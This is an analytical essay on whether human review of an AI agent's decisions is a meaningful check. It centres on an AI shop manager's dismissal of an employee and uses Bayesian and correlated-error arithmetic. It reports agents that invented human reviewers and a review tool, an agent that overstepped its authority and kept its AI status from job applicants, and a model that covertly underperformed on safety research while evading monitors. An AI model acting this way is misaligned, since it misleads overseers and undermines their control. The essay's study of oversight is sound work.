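# Is human review of an AI's consequential decisions a real check when a human manager would have decided the same?

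## What happened when people reviewed an AI manager's decision to fire someone?

Some organisations let AI agents, software systems that take actions as well as answer questions, make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, which shifts to give them and whom to dismiss. They may still want a person to check the most serious of these decisions. Under *review before effect*, a person examines the agent's decision and can approve, change or stop it before it affects anyone. The reviewer's job is to catch unsound decisions. A decision is sound if the facts, reasons and procedure available at the time justified it, whatever happened later.

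A bad decision that looks ordinary is harder to catch than an absurd one, because a reviewer who sees nothing strange in it has little reason to look further, and a human manager might well have made it too. Dismissing a shop assistant for lateness is a serious but ordinary decision. In August 2026, Andon Labs, an AI research startup in San Francisco, announced that it had done this on the recommendation of Luna, the AI agent that manages its shop, after people at the company had reviewed the recommendation. As far as the company knew, no AI manager had fired a human before.

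### The dismissal

The shop, Andon Market, opened around 1 April 2026 in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood and sells books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs took the premises on a three-year lease and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Andon Labs told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It keeps track of the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turning to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

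Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. When the company launched the shop, it promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). So Luna could decide that someone should be fired, but the dismissal took effect only when a person at Andon Labs acted on it.

TechFeed, a Japanese site, gives the most detailed chronology in its summary of an article in The Decoder. Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under the handbook's attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. Andon Labs regards this as a typical failing of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over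 long periods and at acting unprompted.

One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, including one day when the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, recounts that the employee also asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was minding the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

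None of this led Luna to propose a dismissal, and Andon Labs eventually intervened. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company prompted Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the rule but, according to TechFeed, first proposed only a verbal warning. A staff member then pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including written warnings. Luna reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, the breach of spending rules, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

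The Star and The Next Web put the question about fit directly after the memory search and leave out the milder proposal. According to DX Today's podcast *The AI That Fired a Human* (2026), a person had to steer Luna toward the decision. So before Luna recommended dismissal, it had a strong hint that its employer doubted the employee.

The Next Web covers the review in one sentence, reporting only that humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant that a person would deliver it.

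### Where the accounts conflict

Reporters disagree about which version of Claude made the recommendation. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name the more capable Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed the model after the opening, in which case Opus 4.8 recommended the dismissal and The Next Web named an earlier version. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the shop's tablet listed yet another model for Luna, Claude Fable 5.2. This has some bearing on the review, because a person who has learned over several months where an agent tends to go wrong may find that it goes wrong elsewhere after a change of model, even though it has the same name and job.

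Sources disagree on a smaller point, which is what Luna first proposed. TechFeed calls it only a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and several other outlets call it a formal warning. Both may describe the same message, since an employer can treat a spoken warning as a formal step. Either way, Luna first proposed a warning and moved to dismissal after a person at Andon Labs wrote to it again.

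The third conflict, a more serious one, is over whether the employee had received any warnings beforehand. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months and arranged additional training. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also reports that Luna issued repeated warnings. But Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that Luna let every late arrival pass without one. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) cites Andon Labs' own earlier research, in which Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm, forgave all 27 late arrivals they dealt with and gave no warnings.

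The published accounts do not settle this, and they may differ partly because one writer would count a friendly reminder to be on time as a warning and another would not. It is also possible that people at Andon Labs gave the written warnings and some reporters credited Luna with them, or that the warnings came after the earlier research had ended. The timeline leaves little room for that last possibility, because LobsterBlog describes the research as covering four months and dates the dismissal to July, less than four months after the shop opened. Luna first proposed a verbal warning, which suggests that it was not considering any written ones at that moment, but it had also lost track of its own handbook and could have lost track of earlier warnings too.

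Whether the employee had received a written warning mattered because, as TechFeed and Goryachev describe the handbook, it allowed dismissal only for lateness that continued after one. Dismissal was the next step if the employee had already been warned in writing. Otherwise the next step was a written warning, and Luna's first, milder proposal was closer to the rule than its final recommendation. According to TechFeed, Luna changed its recommendation because a staff member said the warnings existed.

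### Andon Labs' defence

Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, defended the outcome. He told reporters that the attendance policy had been clearly stated and that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". He also said that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but that he did not think this was one.

The defence deserves a fair hearing, partly because the company has been candid. It published the episode itself, and in its post of 14 August it described the dismissal as a single event, "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". It presents the shop as a way to study what work under AI managers might be like. Petersson has warned that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that giving such models the power to fire people may lead to a future people do not want. He has not used the case to recommend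 AI managers.

The facts about lateness also look solid. Fewer than five 30-day periods passed between the shop's opening on 1 April and the announcement on 14 August, so at least four of the 17 late arrivals must have fallen within one of them. Unless the employee had good excuses for many of them, the employee crossed the threshold of three. Pirate Wires visited the shop and spoke to a co-worker, who confirmed the firing and called the former colleague unreliable. He seemed untroubled by the firing and was more worried that Luna was failing to make money. This is one colleague's opinion, but he was outside the company's management and had worked in the shop with the employee.

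So the first ground holds for the written warning. It holds for the dismissal only if the warnings were real, because the policy clearly permits dismissal only after a warning.

Petersson's second ground matters most for the review because it is the company's stated standard for overruling Luna. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes it more narrowly than The Next Web does, with human management intervening *only* if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. That rule is sensible for an experiment meant to show what an AI manager does when left alone, but it leaves out a lot as a standard for protecting employees. A dismissal can rest on a miscounted attendance log, skip a step in the employer's own handbook, or punish one person far more harshly than a colleague who did the same thing. Some of these might be unlawful, and all might be considered unethical, but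 a busy reviewer who asks "is this illegal or unethical?" will probably think of discrimination or retaliation and, finding neither, let the decision stand.

The promise to block illegal decisions also works only when a person sees the decision in time. An employee who was saving for a car asked to work through May without a day off, and Luna agreed. LobsterBlog calls this a violation of California labour law. TechFeed says it may have been one, and that Andon Labs, as the employer, would bear the legal risk. Neither reports that anybody stepped in beforehand. Perhaps nobody thought to stop it because the employee had asked for the shifts and the decision looked generous.

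The claim that a human boss would have acted sooner responds to the fear that AI managers will fire people more quickly than humans do. In this one shop, Luna was slow and lenient, and the employee probably kept the job longer than a human manager would have allowed. But how soon another manager would have acted is irrelevant to whether the written warnings existed or whether the reviewers looked for them.

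### The objection that the reviewers had steered the decision

Barmann remarked that Luna seemed to have been "led to this decision by the humans who started this whole project". A subheading in The Next Web also says that Luna did not decide this on its own, and Andon Labs more or less agrees. Pirate Wires quotes the company as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Barmann's remark slightly weakens the case that Luna acted autonomously, but it weakens the case for the review more. Reviewing a decision before it takes effect is supposed to add a second judgement. If people at Andon Labs had already shaped Luna's judgement, they were partly reviewing their own opinion.

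How far that is true depends on which of their messages changed Luna's decision. Some were ordinary supervision. Reminding a manager that a rule exists doesn't tell the manager what to decide, and Luna's first answer after the reminder was mild. Passing on a fact the manager lacks is also supervision, as long as the fact is correct. But asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" invites one answer. A human deputy would understand what the boss wanted to hear, and language models have a well-known tendency to go along with the person they are talking to. LobsterBlog goes further and asserts that Luna complied only after the manager had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. TechFeed's chronology doesn't support a claim that strong, because in it Luna's answer changed after new information about the employee's record. Both accounts could be right if the same message contained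 that information and showed that the manager wanted the employee dismissed.

One point against the objection is that Luna also proposed a final warning and a two-week plan as an alternative to dismissal, which gave the reviewers a milder option and a reason to consider it. Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other models, and the more capable ones also tended to recommend dismissal. This is stronger evidence if the replays left out the leading messages, because otherwise every model received the same push. The strength of the objection also depends on who reviewed the decision. It is much weaker if a colleague who had taken no part in the exchange with Luna read the file afresh, and close to decisive if the person who wrote to Luna also approved the answer.

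Perrigo's (2026) TIME article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and other outlets presented the dismissal as the first time an AI had fired a person. If the steering objection is right, it was closer to a human dismissal for which an AI had prepared the case. That may reassure people who fear AI managers, but it should worry anyone who relies on the review. Andon Labs could cite Luna's recommendation as grounds for the dismissal and its own review as a safeguard against Luna, when both may have come from the same few people.

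### What an approval can show

A review is a *meaningful check* if it would probably have stopped or changed the decision had the decision been unsound. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on something that did not happen. Andon Labs approved a dismissal, but an outsider cannot tell from the approval alone whether a careful reviewer found the dismissal sound or the reviewer would have approved anything.

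It is possible to be exact about how much an approval is worth. Two rates matter: how often the reviewer approves sound decisions, and how often the same reviewer approves unsound ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the approval ratio:

approval ratio = P(approve | sound) ÷ P(approve | unsound)

By Bayes' rule, a reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a decision is sound by the rate at which the reviewer approves sound decisions divided by the rate at which they approve unsound ones. Approval is therefore evidence that the decision is sound only if this ratio is above 1, and the higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence.

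In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are sound and 100 are unsound. The reviewer approves 98% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones, so the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. That lets through 882 sound decisions and 90 unsound ones, which gives an approved decision a 90.7% chance of being sound. The chance was 90% before review, so review added less than one percentage point. The table compares this reviewer with three others who face the same 1,000 recommendations.

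| Reviewer | Approves of the sound | Approves of the unsound | Approval ratio | Chance that an approved decision is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| Rarely objects | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 90.7% |
| Objects to half of everything | 50% | 45% | 1.11 | 90.9% |
| Tells good from bad | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 97.7% |

The third row shows that a high rejection rate does not make a review an effective check, though people often take it as proof of one. This reviewer rejects more than half of the agent's recommendations, but rejects sound ones almost as often as unsound ones, so an approval is very weak evidence that a decision is sound.

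The ratio measures how much an outsider can infer from a reviewer's approval, but whether the review is a meaningful check depends on how often the reviewer stops unsound decisions. A reviewer who approves 95% of sound decisions and 60% of unsound ones has a ratio of about 1.6, so their approval is some evidence that a decision is sound. But they stop only 40% of unsound decisions, so the review is not a meaningful check. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would stop all the unsound ones but would be useless, because they would also block all the sound ones.

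A rejection can be far more informative than an approval. The reviewer in the second row rejects 10 of the 100 unsound decisions and 18 of the 900 sound ones, so more than a third of the rejected recommendations are unsound, compared with a tenth of all recommendations. Andon Labs later blocked a hire that Luna had recommended, and for this reason that block is, in principle, better evidence about its reviewers than the dismissal they let through.

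Even a conscientious reviewer could approve 90% of unsound decisions. Suppose that ten of the 100 unsound decisions are outrageous, such as firing someone for being pregnant, and the other ninety look like everyday management. A reviewer who stops all ten outrageous decisions and none of the others approves exactly 90%. This reviewer could honestly say, as Petersson did, that an illegal or unethical decision would not get through, at least where the illegality was plain to see, but the other ninety would still be approved.

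It would be unfair to assign Andon Labs any of these rates, because one approved dismissal is far too little to estimate them from, and the dismissal may well have been sound. But we can apply the definition to one point, the disputed warnings. Suppose the employee had never received a written warning. The dismissal would then have skipped a step in the shop's own handbook, and the question is whether the review would have revealed that. Luna's recommendation might not have shown it, since Luna had heard about the warnings from a member of staff. Luna did check the full history afterwards and may have found the warnings there, but it had lost the handbook and had formally recorded only six of 17 late arrivals.

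To confirm that the employee had been warned, someone at Andon Labs would have had to open the employee's file and look for a dated written warning. California's SB 947 requires this kind of corroboration, in which a reviewer checks an automated output against supporting information before acting on it. If someone did this, the review was a meaningful check on this point, even though the reviewers approved the dismissal. If they relied on what their colleague had already told Luna, they would have approved it whether or not the warnings existed.

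## Which AI decisions are sent to a person before they take effect?

A reviewer can catch an unsound decision only if it reaches them. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day. If it made forty and a person spent five minutes checking each, the checking would take more than three hours, and Andon Labs would have little reason to have Luna run the shop. An organisation that reviews decisions before they take effect therefore has to choose which ones are serious enough to need a person's approval, the *high-severity decisions*, and leave the rest to the agent. If it sets this threshold badly, it may not find out for a long time, because nobody checks the decisions below it.

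### How an organisation rates a decision

A decision's rating usually depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much money it commits, whether it changes someone's legal position and how badly it could hurt a person. An order for greeting cards scores low on all four. Dismissing a part-time shop assistant costs the employer little, and the employer could in theory rehire them, but it ends a contract and takes away someone's income. Averaging the four scores might give the dismissal a middling rating, so it is safer to use the highest score.

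A hire rates as high-severity because it creates a contract and gives someone a livelihood, so when Luna tried to replace the dismissed employee, Andon Labs, as the legal employer, had the last word. According to TechFeed, Luna proposed an applicant whose record raised several concerns, and read the applicant's many job changes as a sign of broad experience. Andon Labs put the hire on hold until at least one reference was confirmed, and refused it because Luna had not managed to reach any of the referees.

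The hold came only after Luna had given the applicant a paid trial shift. One shift is a small commitment, but an agent can carry out much of a serious decision in steps that each look minor. The condition was still useful, because when Andon Labs replayed the case 21 times with various models, the models recommended the hire in 17 runs even after failing to reach a referee.

In this case people decided which decision needed a person. At other times the agent decides, and it may refer the decisions it finds difficult instead of the serious ones. In one week in April, for example, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule on its own, but told the Board at once when a checkout tool broke. It needed help because it could not get around the broken tool, but it could change the schedule alone, although schedules affect people's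 pay and rest.

### What Andon Labs checked and what it left alone

Before the shop, Andon Labs had an AI agent run a vending machine as a small business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. This was Project Vend, a joint experiment by the two companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Staff handled refunds by hand, and a person reviewed at least some outgoing email. After a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million, one agent drafted an email asking MIT about licensing new algorithms, and the reviewer stopped it from being sent.

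A far more expensive decision took effect without a person's approval. During a "happy hour" promotion, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs put the direct loss at $49,000, more than three times the combined sales of all seven machines. The agent later cancelled orders from the promotion, after someone asked whether it was financially viable, so much of that loss may never have been realized. The company seems to have attached its checks to particular channels, such as email and refunds, which would explain why a silly email needed approval but store credit given away in a chat did not.

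Holding decisions for human review also has drawbacks. When staff were slow to respond while customers waited for refunds, an AI agent acting as chief executive produced a stream of frantic, meaningless notes and tasks.

The same report describes two agents that made false claims about human review. One described a tool that filled an Amazon basket and then paused for a human reviewer to click the final button, but the tool did not exist. Another claimed that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change, and when asked for their names, it invented four people. An organisation therefore needs a record of approval that comes from the reviewer and should not rely on the agent's word.

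Most unreviewed mistakes at Andon Labs' businesses have been cheap. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how its AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". It is reasonable to waste a few groceries if that means a person doesn't have to check every order.

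### How often people approve what an agent asks

There is much better data on coding agents than on shops, because coding agents ask for permission so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

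Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, so that rate doesn't show that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. Closer review is probably part of the explanation, but people can also reject a sound plan because they want something else.

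To measure how often people approve a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 86.4% approved it. The approval rate for ordinary requests is 97%, about 1.12 times as high, so an approval barely raises the odds that a command is safe. This is a rough estimate, since the two rates come from different groups and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that the number of requests wears people down.

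Anthropic responded by changing which actions need a person's approval. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, partly because developers can review and reverse the edits. A separate AI model, called a *classifier*, checks most other actions against more than twenty default rules and allows or blocks them. The rules cover irreversible deletion, weakened security and changes to shared systems, among other things. Anthropic writes the default rules, and customers can edit them. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to proceed. It brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

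In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers faced. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test, which used a weak standard of comparison: people clicking through routine requests. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and firing someone is more like those changes than like a routine command.

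Users also change which actions need their approval. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how this changes with experience. According to notes on that study at jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the rate of user interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%.

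So experienced users seem to replace advance approval with watching the agent and stepping in. Growing trust may not be the only reason. Manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to preferences they already had, according to the study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The habit suits software, where a developer can often stop the agent and restore the old version, but an employer who steps in after an employee has heard a decision about them is too late.

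### What happens when the reviews pile up

The best evidence on volume comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and their 196,212 *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main version, from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using it. They accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed at the same time as a comparison group.

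The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

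The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This counts against the claim that less human review must mean more bad decisions. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had never caught much, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. He and colleagues add that reversals and quick fixes miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, so these measures rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

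An employer has even less evidence to work with. Faulty code may crash or fail a test, and then someone reverses it. But an unfairly dismissed shop assistant may find another job, and the employer's records will show no problem with the dismissal.

Other studies suggest that the pressure on reviewers extends beyond this company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Review rates for pull requests without detected AI use held at about 80%, but those for developers who run fleets of agents dropped below 30%. The agents don't account for all of that gap, because only about half of those developers' work was reviewed in early 2024, before they had the agents. Weighting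 the results by contributor also removes the smaller gap between AI-written and other changes, so some of the difference comes from who uses AI and how their projects already worked.

### Decisions that never reach the threshold

Lowering the threshold gives people more decisions than they can review well, but raising it lets more serious decisions take effect without review. Review would miss some failures at almost any threshold, because the agent never proposes anything. For months Luna did not enforce its own attendance rule, so there was no recommendation to hold or review. One employee told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

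That kind of neglect is pleasant for employees until the employer changes its mind. An employee who is told "no worries" after every late arrival has reason to think lateness is tolerated, and may not improve before it becomes grounds for dismissal. A person who reviews only the dismissal sees a long record of lateness and could easily overlook the manager's part in it.

Leave requests show how routine approvals can add up. Luna and Mona approved all 26 they received, TechFeed reports. Seven came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed, according to LobsterBlog. Hardly anyone would send a day off for review, but a rating of the request alone doesn't account for who else is working, and whether the store can open depends on that.

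The seven-day working week that Luna approved for May was more serious, though it may not have been illegal. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports only that Luna "nearly" broke labour laws, and TechFeed explains that seven consecutive days of work can require an employer to pay a higher rate. If extra pay was the only issue, Andon Labs could have corrected this through payroll, provided somebody noticed.

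The legal problem would have been easy to miss, because each shift was ordinary and it shows up only when someone counts the days worked in a row. Luna later said, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one."

Pay decisions can go wrong in the same way. Success magazine reports that Luna set female employees' wages $2 an hour lower than those of a man it hired. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as experience, and each offer could look reasonable by itself. Andon Labs had promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, which ought to cover wages as well as dismissals. But even a person who approved every offer would have had to compare them to notice the difference.

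## Does it count in a decision's favour that a human manager would have made it?

When Andon Labs announced the dismissal, it asked readers to imagine themselves in Luna's position, with an employee who kept arriving late and leaving the shop closed. "How long would it take you to act?" the company wrote, in a passage Barmann quotes. Petersson answered that a human boss would have acted much sooner. Both were using the *human-manager comparison*, the argument that an AI's decision is acceptable because a human manager would have made it too. A busy reviewer can apply it in seconds, and many probably do so without naming it.

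### What the comparison gets right

Comparing an AI's decision with what a human manager would have decided holds people and machines to the same standard. If a shop may dismiss someone for repeated lateness when a human manager proposes it, it is hard to see why the same dismissal, on the same facts and after the same procedure, should be wrong because software proposed it. A stricter standard for AI could even leave employees worse off if it meant replacing the agent with a person who would make more mistakes.

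That a human manager would have made the same decision is a good argument when an employer is deciding whether to use an AI manager at all, because the employer would compare how often AI and human managers get decisions wrong over many cases. It is a much weaker argument about a single dismissal, because even an AI manager with a better record than any human makes some unsound decisions, and the reviewer is there to find them.

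Workers also have a fair idea of what human managers do. Most people who take a shop job expect trouble if they are often late, even if they haven't read the handbook, and can behave accordingly. The co-worker who spoke to Pirate Wires was not unsettled by the firing, perhaps because people often lose shop jobs this way. At Andon Market the firing was harder to predict than usual, because Luna had tolerated so much lateness.

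Comparing an AI's decision with a human manager's works best when no competent manager would have made it. The Next Web reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. When it wanted a painter for the front of the San Francisco shop, it picked one based in Afghanistan. A reviewer could stop either decision without knowing anything about language models.

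So if no sensible manager would have made a decision, a reviewer has good reason to hold it and ask for an explanation. The decision may still be good. An agent might notice that an employee is late only on days when the first bus doesn't run, and propose a later shift where most managers would have sent a warning. A reviewer who blocked everything unusual would also block the decisions that the agent makes better than people do.

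### What a human manager would also get wrong

A decision can match what a human manager would have decided and still be unsound, because human managers make many unsound decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback in ten, and those with Black-sounding names about one in fifteen. Most résumés of both kinds got no reply, so any single rejection looked normal, and the bias became visible only when the researchers compared equivalent applicants. An AI that had learned to screen résumés the same way would match the human managers' decisions and share their bias.

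An AI's own faults can be just as hard to see in a single case. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Individual results looked like ordinary failures, and the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Researchers exposed the pattern by comparing the model's performance on matched tasks, some framed as safety research and some not. A person who reviews one dismissal at a time has no matched case to compare it with, which is one reason to audit many decisions together.

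The comparison also covers only the verdict, not the reasons for it. A human manager might have dismissed Luna's employee for lateness alone, but Luna also cited a breach of spending rules, apparently the purchase of snacks that Luna had first allowed and then forbidden. A reviewer who thinks "anyone would fire a person who is late that often" approves the dismissal without considering whether it was fair to count the snacks. If it wasn't, an unfair accusation stays in the employee's file. The agent may also give a similar purchase the same weight in a later case, where the employee has been punctual and there is no other ground for dismissal.

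Another difficulty with Petersson's version of the argument is that his imagined manager would have acted much earlier. A manager who followed the handbook would have given a written warning after the third unexcused late arrival in 30 days. The employee might then have improved, or might have ignored the warning and lost the job with little cause for complaint. Luna let eleven late arrivals pass without recording them, then recommended dismissal after its employer intervened. The fair comparison is with a human manager who did the same, whose decision would be much harder to defend than the prompt one Petersson had in mind.

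Managers also differ. One would have fired the employee in the second week and another would have moved the shift to the afternoon, so there is nearly always some manager who would have made the same decision. Some legal tests of unfair dismissal address this by comparing the decision with what a range of reasonable employers might do. A reviewer without such a test will probably imagine a manager much like themselves.

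Some of an AI manager's decisions have no human equivalent. According to The Next Web, Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Human managers also leave unattractive facts out of advertisements, but they don't have to decide whether to mention that they are human. A reviewer therefore can't judge Luna's decision by what a human manager would have done, and has to ask what applicants are entitled to know.

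### One agent in many workplaces

An error that is tolerable in one manager can become serious when one agent manages many workplaces. A manager who distrusts applicants with gaps in their employment history will treat some of them unfairly, but those applicants can try the shop next door, where the manager may not care about gaps. If both shops use the same agent and it rejects an applicant at the first, it will probably reject them at the second too.

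Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects a certain kind of qualified applicant 20% of the time. If ten human managers make this mistake independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the employers all use an agent that always reaches the same verdict on the same person, the chance is 20%.

The example exaggerates the difference. Human managers share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, and an agent's verdict can vary from one run to the next. But each employer's error rate is 20% in both versions, so each could correctly report that its agent was no worse than a human manager. The harm to an applicant rejected by every employer doesn't show up in any one employer's figures.

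### How shared errors weaken a review

Shared errors matter within a single workplace too, because the human-manager comparison relies on agreement between a person and an AI as evidence that a decision is sound. That evidence is weaker if the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Take 1,000 decisions with two possible answers, such as dismiss or keep. The AI gets 10% of them wrong. The reviewer, judging the same cases, also gets 10% wrong, and approves the AI's decision whenever they agree with it. An unsound decision then gets through only when both are wrong, and the formula for how often that happens is:

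P(both wrong) = p_A × p_R + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_R(1 − p_R))

Here p_A is the AI's error rate, p_R is the reviewer's, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. If their error rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same cases.

If the errors are independent, the second term disappears and the result is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so about 10 unsound decisions in 1,000 pass. With a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so about 64 pass. These numbers are illustrative. The table adds two other correlations and shows how each affects the review.

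| Correlation of errors | Unsound decisions approved (of 100) | Sound decisions blocked (of 900) | Share of all decisions approved | Chance that an approved decision is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row. An employer who tested reviewers on a set of old cases would count the same number of mistakes for one who stops 90 of the 100 unsound decisions as for one who stops 36. The employer might even prefer the second, who agrees with the agent more often and delays fewer sound decisions.

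A reviewer can make the same errors as the AI without deferring to it. For example, they may share an assumption about what good employees are like. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so the AI's idea of a normal dismissal probably has much in common with the reviewer's.

They may also rely on the same faulty information, as Luna and its reviewers may have done with the written warnings. An imaginary human manager given that information would have been wrong too, so asking what that manager would have done adds a third opinion but no new information about the warnings.

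### What happened when other models faced the same case

Andon Labs replayed the firing scenario three times with each of seven AI models. According to TechFeed, four of them recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. The only model TechFeed names, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, never recommended dismissal, and TechFeed adds that Andon Labs gave no reason for this. The remaining two did not recommend it every time, so the total number of dismissal recommendations must be between 12 and 16 across the 21 runs.

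A user of the social network X then predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not fire the employee. Andon Labs tested this too, and GPT-4o recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs. The company must have run this model at least five times to get that figure.

GPT-4o had a reputation for sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with its users, and TechFeed suggests that its leniency fits this, though the test can't prove it. But if the replay included Andon Labs' question about whether the employee was "really the right fit", sycophancy should have led GPT-4o to recommend dismissal, because the employer was asking. Perhaps GPT-4o was inclined to be lenient towards the employee, or perhaps the replay left the question out. GPT-4o is also an old model, and The Star reports that weaker models were generally more hesitant to dismiss.

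Andon Labs seems to have run the replay to learn about models rather than to justify the dismissal. It wrote that before the episode "we weren't sure that current AI models would make this decision". The result is useful for that purpose because it shows that Luna's recommendation was not a one-off. This is worth knowing, since Luna once lost its own handbook.

Three runs per model is still very few. A model that would recommend dismissal 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of doing so in all three runs, so some of the four consistent models may be less consistent than they appear. Repeated runs also mostly measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that misreads the attendance rule once may well misread it all three times.

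More capable models were more likely to dismiss, perhaps because they are better judges of a bad attendance record, quicker to notice what the employer wants, or more ruthless, as Petersson fears. The replay alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first counts in favour of the dismissal.

### Whether several models count as several opinions

An employer could use such a replay as a review by asking seven models about each dismissal and going ahead if most of them agreed. This would be cheap and seem thorough. Its value would depend on whether the models make different mistakes, and research suggests they often don't.

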